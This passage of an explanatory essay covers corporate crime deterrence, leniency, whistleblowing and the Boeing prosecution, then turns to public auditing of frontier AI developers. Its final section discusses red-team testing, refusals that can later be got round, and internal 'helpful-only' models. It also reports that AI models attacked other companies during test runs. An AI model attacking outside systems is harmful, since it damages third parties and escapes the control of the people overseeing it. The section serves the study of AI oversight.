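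In 62% of the cases, prosecutors charged the company and separately indicted at least one related individual. Of the individuals charged, 54% were not high-level officials, 23% were owners, 13% were board members, and 10% were managers or supervisors. The owner of a firm with 20 employees may well have personally made the decision that led to the charges, so these figures provide little evidence about the risk to an executive at a large company.

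Environmental crime was the most common offence, with 41 of the 110 cases. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has its own criminal investigators, called special agents. The law requires at least 200 of them, but one advocacy group counted only 140, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The EPA Can’t Stop Polluters When the Trump Administration Cuts Enforcement Staff*. That is fewer than three per state. Their work also extends beyond pollution by ordinary businesses, since in 2025 the EPA made foreign-affiliated criminal networks one of its priorities.

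EPA (2026) reports more criminal charges in fiscal year 2025 than in any year since 2016. Outsiders now find that claim harder to check because the agency no longer lists criminal cases in its public enforcement database, according to EDGI's *EPA’s Enforcement Report Press Release*, a critical commentary by a group that monitors federal environmental data. The number of investigators may also fall. The agency as a whole had lost 3,917 staff since January 2025, according to Environmental Protection Network (2026), an organisation of former EPA employees, and the administration had proposed cutting enforcement staff by 19%.

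Workplace safety prosecutors have even less support. OSHA has no criminal investigators, so it refers cases to the Department of Justice. The main crime under the 1970 workplace safety law, a wilful violation that causes a worker's death, carries at most six months in prison for a first offence. Federal prosecutors have brought fewer than 200 such cases since 1970. They can spend the same time on a fraud case that carries a sentence of many years.

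### Operation Ill Wind

With enough time and people, prosecutors can break up crime at large companies. In 1986 an employee of a defence contractor told the authorities that a consultant had offered to sell him confidential information about a bid. He agreed to help with the investigation, which became known as Operation Ill Wind. The FBI and Navy investigators tapped telephones for months and found that consultants were bribing Pentagon officials for secret details of contracts and selling the information to companies.

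Agents searched offices across the country in June 1988. Prosecutors later brought cases against more than 60 contractors, consultants and officials. Melvyn Paisley, a former assistant secretary of the Navy, received four years in prison, and the computer company Unisys agreed to pay $190 million. Fines and other recoveries totaled about $622 million.

An ordinary cost audit would have had little chance of detecting the use of stolen information, because a company that wins a contract that way can still bill accurately for its work. Investigators needed an informant and wiretaps, and some of the cases took years to finish.

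The case can't show whether prosecution deterred leaks, because nobody knows how many went undetected before or after it, and because Congress also passed stricter rules on bid information in 1988. The recoveries were less than 1% of the roughly $80 billion the Pentagon was spending on procurement each year, although that comparison leaves out what prison meant to the people convicted.

### What the research reviews found

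Reviews of many studies are useful because a single case has no comparison group. In *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) identified 265 eligible studies of whether laws, regulators and punishment reduce corporate offending. Their definition of offending included civil and administrative violations as well as crimes, so "punitive sanctions" covers much more than criminal conviction.

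They converted the results to common scales and averaged them. In the table, the effect is a correlation, and a positive number means that more punishment went with less offending. The p-value is the chance of seeing an average at least this far from zero if there were no true effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

| Measure | Whose offending | Results averaged | Mean effect | p-value |
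|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive sanctions | Individuals | 11 | 0.029 | 0.600 |
| Punitive sanctions | Companies | 10 | 0.083 | 0.110 |
| Punitive sanctions | Companies, followed over time | 2 | −0.053 | 0.12 |
| Punitive sanctions | Geographic areas | 3 | 0.008 | 0.923 |
| Combined measures | Individuals | 5 | 0.096 | 0.045 |
| Combined measures | Companies | 6 | 0.114 | 0.029 |

Punitive sanctions had no significant average effect at any level, including in the studies that used a different scale. Combined measures, which mix several types of intervention, had a small but significant effect on both individuals and companies. A correlation of 0.114 is weak, accounting for only about 1.3% of the variation in offending. All the combined results also come from studies of a single point in time, so they can't show whether the enforcement came before the change in conduct.

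The results for regulatory policy, which includes inspections, were inconsistent. At the company level, eight results that compared groups showed a large and significant reduction in offending, while 18 correlations averaged slightly below zero. The review's abstract describes none of the company-level results as significant, which doesn't match the detailed figures.

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) examined the question again, using 80 effect sizes from 58 studies. Regulatory policy was the only single approach that significantly deterred companies, and that result depended on the type of study. Combined approaches again worked for both individuals and companies. All four researchers had also worked on the 2014 review, so the second review does not independently confirm the first. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which grades such reviews, rates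 its confidence in the 2014 review as high and in the 2016 review as low.

### Why a null average doesn't prove that punishment fails

The average correlation for punitive sanctions on companies was 0.083, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.18. That interval includes both zero and 0.114, the significant result for combined measures, so the data can't show that combined measures work better than punishment alone. For five company-level results on the other scale, the interval ran from −1.10 to 1.50, which includes no effect and large effects in either direction.

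Small studies often miss small effects. If the true correlation is 0.1, a study of 100 companies has about a 17% chance of finding a statistically significant result. A study would need nearly 800 companies to have an 80% chance. Averaging the results of several small studies helps, but many of the averages in the review include fewer than ten studies.

Punishment, like inspection, also falls more often on the worst companies, and this can hide any good it does. Better enforcement can even make official figures look worse. Suppose inspectors find 5% of 1,000 violations, or 50. If they double their detection rate to 10% and the extra risk of being caught reduces violations to 800, they will record 80. A researcher who counts recorded violations would see a 60% increase, although actual violations fell by 20%.

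These problems could hide a deterrent effect, but others could exaggerate one. Simpson and colleagues generally found stronger deterrence in older studies, and in studies of punishment that used neither experiments nor statistical controls. Self-reported data also tended to give stronger effects than official records. Better research might therefore show less deterrence. Overall, nobody appears to have demonstrated a reliable effect from punishment alone, but the studies are too weak to rule out a modest one.

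### Braithwaite's reply

Braithwaite (2016) replied to the 2016 review in the same journal with *In Search of Donald Campbell*. He accepted its conclusions as credible within the limits of the data, but thought they would be more persuasive if researchers also considered evidence that the review's criteria had left out.

His main objection concerns what the researchers were trying to measure. People who study armed robbery want to know whether there are fewer robberies, but those who study safety violations mostly care about deaths and injuries. A study that shows fewer injuries after inspections is therefore useful evidence, even if it doesn't measure crime.

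The argument is good, but it lets researchers more easily select the evidence they like. A systematic review fixes its rules for including studies in advance, partly to prevent this. Braithwaite had also spent decades arguing for a mixture of persuasion and punishment, which the combined results seem to support. He acknowledged that researchers still have to work out what kind of mixture is best.

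### Inspections with and without penalties

In *A new estimate of the impact of OSHA inspections*, Haviland, Burns and colleagues (2012) linked workers' compensation records to inspections of Pennsylvania manufacturing firms from 1998 to 2005. Injuries that caused lost working time fell by an average of 19 to 24% a year in the two years after an inspection with a penalty. Inspections without a penalty had no such effect, and the researchers found none at workplaces with fewer than 20 or more than 250 employees.

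This suggests that penalties matter, but inspectors impose penalties where they find violations, so the penalised workplaces had more to fix. The study of random inspections in California avoided this problem but couldn't isolate the effect of penalties.

The effect has also varied widely over time. Gray and Mendeloff (2005), in *The Declining Effects of Osha Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries, 1979–1998*, estimated that an inspection with a penalty reduced injuries by about 19% in 1979–85, 11% in 1987–91 and a statistically insignificant 1% in 1992–98. They could not fully explain the decline. If the Pennsylvania estimate is right, the effect then returned, so it is risky to assume that either figure would hold for another period or industry.

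The reductions in injuries may occur simply because employers correct the violations that inspectors cite, or because a penalty makes managers pay more attention to safety in general. *Inside the Black Box* (Mendeloff and Gray, 2005) tested these explanations by comparing types of injury. Citations for a particular hazard could reduce the injuries related to it, but inspections also reduced a wider range of injuries, which supports the second explanation.

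These are mostly modest civil penalties. Becker's formula would predict little response to them, because the chance of an inspection and the fine are both small. Managers may instead react to the embarrassment, or to learning that their workplace is more dangerous than they thought. If so, a small penalty can do a lot of good where managers hadn't noticed a problem, but it may do less where they knew about the danger and decided it would cost too much to fix.

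### What nursing-home managers expected

A more direct way to test the theory is to ask managers what they expect to happen if they break the rules. *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (Braithwaite and Makkai, 1991) reports interviews with the chief executives of 410 Australian nursing homes. The homes averaged about 40 employees, and the chief executive usually controlled the whole organisation. This avoided one difficulty of studying large companies, where senior managers may not know what their staff are doing.

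Government teams had recently rated each home against 31 standards, covering matters such as health care, privacy and fire safety. Braithwaite and Makkai asked each manager to estimate the chance that the government would detect continued breaches, the chance of each sanction after detection, and how severe that sanction would be. They measured severity against the loss of federal funding for new residents, which counted as 1. For each sanction, the expected penalty was

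chance of detection × chance of sanction × severity

On average, managers put the chance of federal detection at 76% and the chance of then losing all federal funding at 42%. Their median rating for the severity of that loss was 5. A manager who gave those answers would have an expected penalty of 0.76 × 0.42 × 5, or about 1.6. The researchers added the results for five sanctions.

The total did not predict which homes complied. Neither did the perceived chance or severity of sanctions, except for one result in the wrong direction that disappeared when the researchers removed extreme values. The chance of detection by a state government had a small positive correlation with compliance, of about 0.1, but this was no longer significant in the fullest model. The theory predicted compliance no better among profit-making homes, managers who owned the home or managers who said they thought about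 the legal consequences.

Criminal prosecution with a $2,000 fine had a median severity of 0.5, half that of losing funding for new residents. Managers worried more about the funding and the licence than about a small criminal fine.

The study is strong evidence against the idea that managers decide whether to comply by multiplying the chance of being caught and punished by the size of the penalty. It is weaker evidence on whether penalties are necessary, because it can't show how homes would behave without inspections and possible sanctions, which every home faced. Some managers admitted that they were guessing the probabilities, which would weaken any correlation between their estimates and compliance. The researchers also suspected that managers greatly overestimated their chances of detection and punishment. If nearly all managers took the threat seriously, it may not explain why some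 complied more than others.

### Certainty and severity

Research on ordinary crime suggests something similar. In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment does. He found little evidence that lengthening already long prison sentences deters enough crime to justify the cost. The evidence that certainty deters is stronger for the chance of arrest than for the chance of conviction or prison after an arrest.

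Nagin's evidence mostly concerns people who commit crimes such as burglary, and a company with lawyers may think further ahead. But workplace safety research also suggests that the probability and the size of a penalty are not interchangeable. In *A Behavioral Approach to Compliance*, Gray and Scholz found that the two had different effects on accidents, contrary to the standard formula for the expected penalty. They predicted that 10% more inspections with penalties would reduce accidents by 2%.

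This is another reason to doubt the recommendation to use few inspectors and enormous fines. If companies respond more to the chance of being caught, an agency gains more from finding a larger share of violations than from raising the maximum fine. The agency still needs some penalty if, as the results from Pennsylvania suggest, inspections without one achieve little.

In more recent work, Braithwaite tries to combine frequent accountability with limited punishment. Braithwaite (2018), in *Minimally Sufficient Deterrence*, sees dangers both in punishing as much as possible and in hardly punishing at all, and recommends trying other forms of support and control until the offending stops. Braithwaite (2022), in *Maximal Accountability with Minimally Sufficient Punishment*, applies the idea to companies. He argues that everyone responsible for a corporate crime should answer for it, including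 executives, company divisions, the company's auditors and other firms that took part, but that the punishment should be no greater than necessary.

This proposal would address the problem of managers who let the company take the punishment, and it fits the evidence that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity. However, researchers have not tested it as a whole. It would also need many more investigators than prosecutors have now, or much more help from people inside the companies, because somebody has to establish what each person knew and did.

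## Leniency, self-reporting and whistleblowers

Prosecution and internal compliance depend on each other. Prosecutors seldom discover corporate crime without help from inside the company. Operation Ill Wind, for example, began with an employee who agreed to inform. A company's compliance staff are better placed to find such crime, but they have little influence over a manager who doesn't fear a prosecutor or a regulator. However, the fear of prosecution can also persuade a company not to look for violations at all.

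### How punishment can discourage policing

American companies are generally strictly liable for their employees' crimes at work, so a good compliance programme is no defence, even if the employee broke company policy. Arlen (1994) pointed out in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* that this can penalise companies for policing themselves, because policing deters some violations but uncovers others, for which prosecutors can then punish the company.

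Suppose a company commits ten violations a year. Each has a 5% chance of detection and carries a penalty of $200 million, so the expected penalty is $100 million a year. The company then sets up a monitoring unit, which cuts violations to five a year. However, the unit's files and interviews make the remaining violations easier for prosecutors to find, raising the chance of detection to 30%. The expected penalty is now 5 × 30% × $200 million, or $300 million a year, which is three times the original amount before counting the cost of the unit.

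If policing changes the number of violations from N<sub>0</sub> to N<sub>1</sub> and the detection probability from p<sub>0</sub> to p<sub>1</sub>, it lowers the expected penalty only when

N<sub>1</sub> ÷ N<sub>0</sub> < p<sub>0</sub> ÷ p<sub>1</sub>

In the example, the unit would have to prevent more than five-sixths of the violations before the company saved anything.

The paradox doesn't apply to every precaution. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) separates preventive measures from policing measures. A lock on a pharmaceutical warehouse, for example, prevents theft without making the company's past violations any easier to find. Strict liability encourages preventive measures well, because the company keeps the whole benefit, but it can discourage policing measures such as monitoring, investigating and reporting.

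Employees may also doubt that the company will carry out its threats. Before a violation, management wants them to believe that it will investigate and report any crime. Once a crime has happened, however, reporting it may cost the company $200 million, and employees can foresee this. Arlen and Kraakman argue that strict liability can't solve this problem but a legal duty to investigate and report can, because the company then loses by keeping quiet.

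### Reduced penalties with something left to pay

Arlen and Kraakman prefer a "composite" regime for most situations, in which the law sets a high penalty and reduces it for companies that fulfil their duties to monitor, investigate and report. A company that fulfils all of these duties still pays a residual penalty equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection.

Suppose each violation in the example does $10 million of harm. If the company polices itself and the probability of detection is 30%, the residual penalty is $10 million ÷ 30%, or about $33 million. The company's expected penalty for its five remaining violations is then $50 million a year, compared with $100 million if it doesn't police itself and faces the full penalty. It will therefore pay up to $50 million a year for the monitoring unit, which equals the harm the unit prevents.

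There are two reasons not to let a company with a good compliance programme off entirely. First, courts can judge some precautions much better than others. They can check whether a company recorded its brokers' calls, but they would struggle to tell whether its bonus scheme was pushing staff to cut corners. A company that still faces some liability has a reason to fix the bonus scheme anyway. Second, a company that escapes all liability can sell its product at a price that doesn't cover the harm it causes, and so sell too much of it. Paying companies to report their own crimes would be worse still, because a company could profit from a crime and then collect the reward for reporting it.

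For this calculation, the government needs to know the harm and the probability of detection, but it usually has only rough estimates of both. Courts also have to distinguish real monitoring from sham monitoring. Arlen and Kraakman assume that companies try to maximise profits, but acknowledge that managers of large public companies may have other priorities. They think this weakens every form of corporate liability and may justify separate incentives for individuals.

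### When reporting pays

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, give the condition for self-reporting, a company's disclosure of its own violation before the authorities find it. Let s be the full penalty, p the detection probability and r the reduced penalty for those who report. A violator reports if

r ≤ p × s

If the full penalty is $200 million and the detection probability is 5%, hiding the violation costs the company $10 million on average. Reporting saves money only if leniency cuts the penalty below $10 million, or 5% of the full amount. If whistleblowers raise the detection probability to 30%, hiding costs $60 million on average, and reporting saves money if leniency cuts the penalty below 30% of the full amount.

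This assumes that the company cares only about its average loss, that it knows the detection probability, and that an investigation always reaches the right answer. It also leaves out delay and any costs besides the penalty. The last two rows of the table each relax one of these assumptions. The third row uses the 10% discount rate and eight-year wait from the earlier example of a delayed fine.

| Situation | Expected cost of hiding | Reporting pays if the reduced penalty is below |
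|---|---|---|
| 5% detection | $10 million | $10 million (5%) |
| 30% detection | $60 million | $60 million (30%) |
| 30% detection, with the penalty for hiding due in eight years | $28 million | $28 million (14%) |
| 30% detection, with $30 million in private lawsuits once the violation is known | $69 million | $39 million (19.5%) |

Private lawsuits make self-reporting less attractive because a company that reports is certain to face them. A prosecutor who offers to reduce the fine usually can't reduce the damages from those lawsuits.

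Leniency can also be too generous. If a violation carries an expected penalty of $10 million, but a company can report itself and pay $2 million instead, it will commit the violation whenever doing so earns it more than $2 million. Kaplow and Shavell avoid this by setting the penalty for self-reporting, r, equal to the expected penalty for not reporting, p × s, which leaves the incentive to obey the law unchanged.

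Kaplow and Shavell show that such a self-reporting scheme saves enforcement costs, since the authority need not investigate those who have confessed. The saving may be modest. Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies have committed a violation, and an agency examines 5% of companies at random. It examines 50 companies without self-reporting and 45 with it, because it samples only the 900 that haven't confessed. But the agency now knows about all 100 violations instead of about five, and it can order the companies to repair whatever is still causing harm. Kaplow and Shavell's basic model doesn't include that benefit, which may be the main one for a safety regulator.

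### Compliance credit in the sentencing guidelines

The US sentencing guidelines for organisations, in force since 1991, come close to a composite regime. A judge multiplies a base fine, which reflects the seriousness of the offence, by a number that depends on the company's "culpability score". Every company starts with five points. It loses three for an effective compliance programme, and five for reporting the offence promptly before an investigation, cooperating fully and accepting responsibility. A company with at least 5,000 employees gains five points if senior executives took part in the offence.

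| Company | Score | Fine as a multiple of the base fine |
|---|---|---|
| No credit | 5 | 1 to 2 |
| Effective programme | 2 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Reports and cooperates | 0 | 0.05 to 0.2 |
| Very large company, executives involved, no credit | 10 | 2 to 4 |
| Very large company, executives involved, reports and cooperates | 5 | 1 to 2 |

For an ordinary company, reporting cuts the fine by 90 to 95%, which is barely enough to make reporting worthwhile when the chance of detection is 5%. For the very large company, reporting only halves the fine, so it pays only if the chance of detection is above 50%. Such a company usually can't claim credit for its compliance programme either, because its executives were involved. The guidelines thus offer the weakest incentive to report where insiders probably know the most. Arlen and Kraakman likewise concluded that the guidelines don't give companies adequate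 reasons to monitor, investigate and report.

Courts have rarely given the credit for a compliance programme. Only 11 of the 4,946 organisations sentenced in the guidelines' first 30 years received it, according to the Sentencing Commission. This figure may understate how common good programmes are, since a company with one may avoid the crime or persuade prosecutors not to charge it.

Prosecutors can offer more leniency than a judge can. Under the Justice Department Criminal Division's policy, revised in May 2025, a company that reports voluntarily, cooperates and fixes the cause will normally escape prosecution if there are no aggravating circumstances. It still has to give up its profits from the crime. If those were $10 million, reporting would cost the company that amount, while hiding the crime would cost an expected $10.5 million, which is a 5% chance of being caught and losing $210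 million. So even with a promise not to prosecute, a company gains little by reporting when detection is unlikely.

### Defence contractors: from invitation to duty

In defence contracting, the US government first invited companies to report their own misconduct and later required them to. After a series of scandals over contractors' bills, President Reagan appointed a commission under David Packard, a co-founder of Hewlett-Packard and former deputy secretary of defence. In 1986 the Packard Commission urged contractors to govern themselves better, with codes of conduct and internal controls, instead of relying on government auditors to catch their mistakes. A group of large contractors promised to do so, and the Department of Defense opened a voluntary disclosure programme the same year.

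A GAO review published in 1996 counted 325 disclosures by 138 contractors from 1986 to 1994, or about 40 a year, which is few for an industry with thousands of contractors. Operation Ill Wind was under way for part of that period, so there was plenty of misconduct to disclose.

Disclosure became compulsory in December 2008. A clause in the federal procurement rules for larger contracts, FAR 52.203-13, requires a contractor to tell the agency's inspector general in writing when it has "credible evidence" of certain federal crimes connected with the contract, including fraud and bribery, or of a violation of the False Claims Act. The government can bar a company from new contracts if its senior managers knowingly fail to disclose.

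That threat raises the expected cost of hiding a violation. If losing government business would cost the company $300 million on top of a $200 million penalty, a 5% chance of detection makes the expected cost $25 million instead of $10 million. Reporting is then cheaper as long as the reduced penalty is below 12.5% of the full one. Since 2008, the DoD inspector general has received far more disclosures a year than under the voluntary programme. Some of the increase may be minor matters, such as an employee's false timesheet, that a cautious lawyer would rather report than argue about.

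Arlen's paradox leaves a gap in the duty, because a company that never investigates may never have credible evidence to disclose. The clause is meant to close the gap by requiring many contractors, though not small businesses or suppliers of commercial products, to run internal controls capable of finding misconduct. Somebody then has to audit those controls, and DCAA did that work badly in most of the cases GAO reviewed in 2009.

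### Paying whistleblowers

A company that decides not to investigate still can't easily stop its employees from noticing problems. The False Claims Act, which dates from 1863, lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it. A company found liable owes three times the government's loss, plus penalties. The person who sued typically receives 15% to 30% of the recovery, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*.

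The reward has to compensate for a serious risk. Suppose an employee expects to lose $1.5 million in future earnings by speaking up, and the case has a 25% chance of recovering $20 million. A 20% share would be $4 million, which makes the expected reward $1 million, so an employee who cared only about money would stay silent. If the case could recover $40 million, the expected reward would be $2 million and the same employee would sue. Rewards based on a share of the money recovered therefore work better for large frauds than for small ones, and they give employees no financial reason to report a dangerous practice that cost the government nothing.

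Settlements and judgments reached a record of more than $6.8 billion in fiscal year 2025. Over $5.3 billion, about 78%, came from suits that whistleblowers had started. If the government collects all the money from those suits, whistleblowers would receive roughly $0.8 to $1.6 billion under the usual range of rewards. Whistleblowers filed 1,297 new suits, up from 980 the year before, while the government opened 401 investigations.

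The record 2025 total includes large judgments under appeal, among them $1.6 billion against Janssen, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, according to the Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*. Without that judgment, the total would be about $5.2 billion, which is well above the $3.1 billion of 2024 but below the previous record of $6.2 billion from 2014 (both figures are from the law firm Paul Hastings). Health care accounted for more than $5.7 billion of the 2025 total, leaving about $1.1 billion for everything else, including defence.

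Recoveries show that whistleblowers bring in cases, but not how much they raise the probability of detection. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) offers some evidence from frauds at large American companies. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. The difference fits the theory, because health companies bill the government heavily and their employees can often claim a reward. But health care differs from other industries in many ways, and the study covers only detected frauds.

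Companies object that a large reward may tempt employees to bypass the compliance staff, or to wait while the losses and their own payout grow. A suit can also harm an innocent company, and the Justice Department joins only a minority of suits. But a company whose employees can sue has good reason to take their internal complaints seriously.

The Act offers companies a smaller reward for reporting than it offers their employees. A company that discloses promptly and cooperates can have its damages cut from three times the loss to twice the loss. If there are no other penalties, disclosing saves the company money on average only when the chance of detection is above two-thirds. Department lawyers can accept less in a settlement, but their policy requires at least full compensation for the loss. Settling for that minimum lowers the threshold to about one-third. The Act also can't be used against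 a company that takes no federal money, a gap that some legislatures have tried to fill for employees of AI developers.

### Deferred prosecution and the Boeing case

Prosecutors who have a case against a large company may not want to take it to trial. In a deferred prosecution agreement, they file a charge but promise to drop it if the company meets certain conditions, usually for about three years. The company typically admits the facts, pays a fine and promises to improve its compliance programme. Some agreements also require a monitor, an outsider paid by the company who checks whether it is keeping its promises and reports to the prosecutors.

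An agreement with prosecutors is attractive because it can change how a company works without causing a collapse like Arthur Andersen's. Its success depends on whether prosecutors notice a breach and are willing to act on it.

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had deliberately misled the FAA about MCAS, and filed a deferred prosecution agreement the same day. Boeing admitted responsibility and agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines and $243.6 million of it a criminal fine. The agreement did not require an independent monitor, so prosecutors relied on Boeing's own reports about its compliance programme.

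The three-year term was due to end on January 7, 2024, two days after the door plug blew out of the Alaska Airlines aircraft. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, prosecutors told the court in May that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to "design, implement, and enforce" a programme to prevent and detect fraud throughout its operations. Boeing disagreed, but in July it agreed to plead guilty and have an independent monitor. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected that deal in December 2024, partly because it gave the court too little say over the monitor.

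The agreement the two sides signed in May 2025 was no stronger. It was a non-prosecution agreement, in which the government promised to drop the charge. Boeing agreed to pay or invest a further $1.1 billion. According to eTurboNews' *Families of Boeing 737 MAX Crash Victims File Emergency Appeal*, this included a $243.6 million fine and $444.5 million for the victims' families, with the rest going to Boeing's own compliance, safety and quality work. Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing could choose its own compliance consultant instead of accepting an independent monitor. That recreates the weakness of the old audit system in Gujarat, where plants picked and paid their own auditors.

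O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. He wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public" (Insurance Journal, 2026), but said he had no authority to reject it.

Some of the families appealed and lost. In *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), decided on March 31, three Fifth Circuit judges held that prosecutors had consulted the families properly about the 2025 agreement, and that the challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot because Boeing's breach had released the government from it. They also held that the law on victims' rights gave them no jurisdiction to review whether dropping the charge was in the public interest. The families' lawyer, Paul Cassell, complained in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the same court had called their challenge premature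 in 2023 and now called it too late. Curley (2026), in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, reported in May that the court had refused to reconsider.

Prosecutors had a serious argument for settling, because a trial might have ended in acquittal. In 2022, a jury had acquitted the only individual they charged, former Boeing pilot Mark Forkner. Boeing's lawyer told the appeals court that more than 60 families actively supported the deal, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). The breach cost Boeing money, and the government can refile the charge if Boeing breaks the new agreement.

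Even so, the case weakens the threat behind future agreements. The government judged that Boeing had broken its first agreement, but the company ended up with no conviction and no independent monitor. Its victims could not get a court to examine whether the outcome was adequate, and the judge doubted that it was but could not reject it. In practice, only the prosecutors could enforce the agreement, and they had their own reasons to avoid a trial.

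### Paper programmes

If a compliance programme earns leniency, a company may set one up for that purpose. It can write a code of conduct, show employees a training video and open a hotline without changing how managers make decisions. The programme then protects the company from prosecutors without making the public any safer.

The finding against Boeing supports this objection, since the company had promised prosecutors a working programme and had more than three years to build it. Short and Toffel's finding that promises of self-policing were less reliable when made under threat also supports it. But neither finding shows how common paper programmes are.

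Prosecutors can't easily tell from their own cases whether a company's compliance programme is real, because they mostly see companies whose programmes failed. If 500 companies have real programmes and 500 have programmes that exist only on paper, and 2% of the first group and 10% of the second commit a crime, prosecutors will see 60 offenders, 10 of which have real programmes. A prosecutor who gives every offender credit for its programme will be wrong in 50 of the 60 cases. One who treats every failure as proof of a sham will be wrong in the other 10, and will leave companies with less reason to build real programmes.

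The Criminal Division has published guidance on evaluating compliance programmes since 2017 and has revised it several times. Prosecutors use it to assess whether a programme is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works in practice. Design is the easiest part for a company to fake. To judge the rest, prosecutors can check whether compliance staff have direct access to the board and to the company's data, whether managers who broke the rules lost their bonuses, and how the company found the violation. Catching the crime early is at least some evidence that a programme works.

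Prosecutors make these judgements after a crime, often years later and from records the company's lawyers have gathered. A more demanding test would put a known fault into the system and see who reports it, as the drug company's quality manager did with his understrength samples. Somebody would have to run it before anything had gone wrong, when prosecutors usually have no case.

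## What public bodies can audit at frontier AI developers

A public auditor, unlike a prosecutor, can examine a company before anything goes wrong. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, distinguish three kinds of audit for an AI developer. A governance audit examines how the company manages risk, including how it assigns responsibilities and what it would do in an emergency. A security audit examines whether an intruder or a disloyal employee could steal the model. A model audit examines what the model can do and how it behaves.

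An auditor with "black-box" access can send the model questions and read the answers, as a customer can. "White-box" access adds the model's internals, meaning the numbers adjusted during training and the calculations that lead to each answer. "Gray-box" access falls between the two and might, for example, show the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. With any of these, the auditor still needs separate permission to read the company's files, question its staff or enter its buildings.

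| What to audit | What an auditor would want to know | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Whether the company follows its safety framework, and who can overrule its safety staff | Internal documents, records of decisions, interviews |
| Security | Whether somebody could steal or alter the model | Site visits, network records, permission to attempt a break-in |
| Training | What the model learned from, and when dangerous abilities appeared | Training data and logs, saved copies of the unfinished model |
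| Internal deployment | What the model is allowed to do inside the company, and what it has done | The versions that employees use, their permissions and their usage logs |
| Release | What a customer could get the model to do | Queries for simple tests, often the internals for harder ones |

Model audits vary a lot in difficulty. The easiest is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that a computer can score. It requires only black-box access. In an adversarial test, specialists try to make the model do something harmful, such as explain how to carry out a cyberattack. They learn more if they can examine the model's internals or give it software tools for long tasks. The slowest audits study the model's effect on people, for example by testing whether novices do better at a dangerous task with its help. These may require data on how customers use the model, or a trial with volunteers.

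Black-box tests can lead an auditor to underestimate or overestimate a model's capabilities. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to fulfil it, and somebody may later find a way round the refusal. A model may also score highly on a benchmark only because the test questions were in its training data, which an auditor can't check without seeing that data.

### What a test before release misses

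*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how much the version of a model employees use can differ from the one customers get. Employees may use a "helpful-only" model, which the company has trained to comply with any request. They may also let it read the company's code, change experimental software, start training runs and give instructions to other AI models.

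Internal models also change more often than released ones. Customers want a product that stays the same from week to week, but engineers inside the company can keep retraining a model on their own code, connect it to new tools and make several variants of it. A model may move from an experiment to daily use without anyone deciding to deploy it.

Laws that require a new assessment after a "material" change mostly let the company judge what is material. Suppose a company reassesses a model only when a change raises its score on a hacking test by at least 10%. It then makes 20 changes that each raise the score by 2%. None of them triggers a reassessment, but compounded, they raise the score by about 49%. A rule could avoid this by requiring a comparison with the last audited version instead of the version just before.

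Kwon and Casper base their argument on the text of laws and bills as of January 2026, not on cases of companies evading them. Later events support their concern. According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, OpenAI and Anthropic have both admitted that their models attacked other companies during test runs. An audit of what customers can do with a finished product would not cover test runs like these.

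It is hard to say how much of a developer's internal activity a law should cover. A law that covers every experiment will burden ordinary research. But if the law exempts research, the developer can describe almost any internal use of its models as research, because using a model to write code for the next one is both internal use and research.

### Choosing between public and private auditors

Stein and colleagues compared nine existing audit systems to work out which audits a government should do itself. Eight were American and covered aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, government contractors and power grids. The ninth was the European Union's system for large online platforms.

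They rated each industry on up to seven factors:

- how uncertain its risks are
- how much harm it could do to outsiders
- how much attention the public pays to it
- how concentrated its market is
- how costly it is to verify a company's claims
- how sensitive the information is
- how rare the necessary skills are

The longer version of the paper, *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024), counts a low rating as 1, a medium one as 2 and a high one as 3. Nuclear cybersecurity had the highest average, 2.66, followed by aviation at 2.43, while accounting and radio devices were lowest at 1.43. Advanced AI could fall anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86 because people disagree so much about its risks.

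Market concentration has a standard measure, the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares. The researchers assumed six AI developers, two with 25% of the market each and four with 12.5%. That gives

2 × 25<sup>2</sup> + 4 × 12.5<sup>2</sup> = 1,875

which they rated as high.

Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves in industries with dangerous, poorly understood risks and few companies. From this pattern the researchers derived a rule with three steps:

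1. Decide whether the audit is critical. It is critical if the risks are serious or uncertain, if claims are hard to verify, or if the information would be dangerous in the wrong hands. A critical audit needs a public body or an auditor that a public body appoints. A company should choose its own auditor only when the risks are well understood and the test is standardised.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access for the job, or could build them efficiently. Private auditors have an advantage when there are many audits to do and little of the information is sensitive.
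3. Pick the type of auditor whose strengths match those needs.

Under this rule, government staff or government-appointed experts would test AI models for national security risks, with access to the models' internals where necessary. Private firms under public supervision could handle governance audits, most security audits and simple benchmarks.

I would hesitate over the governance audits.

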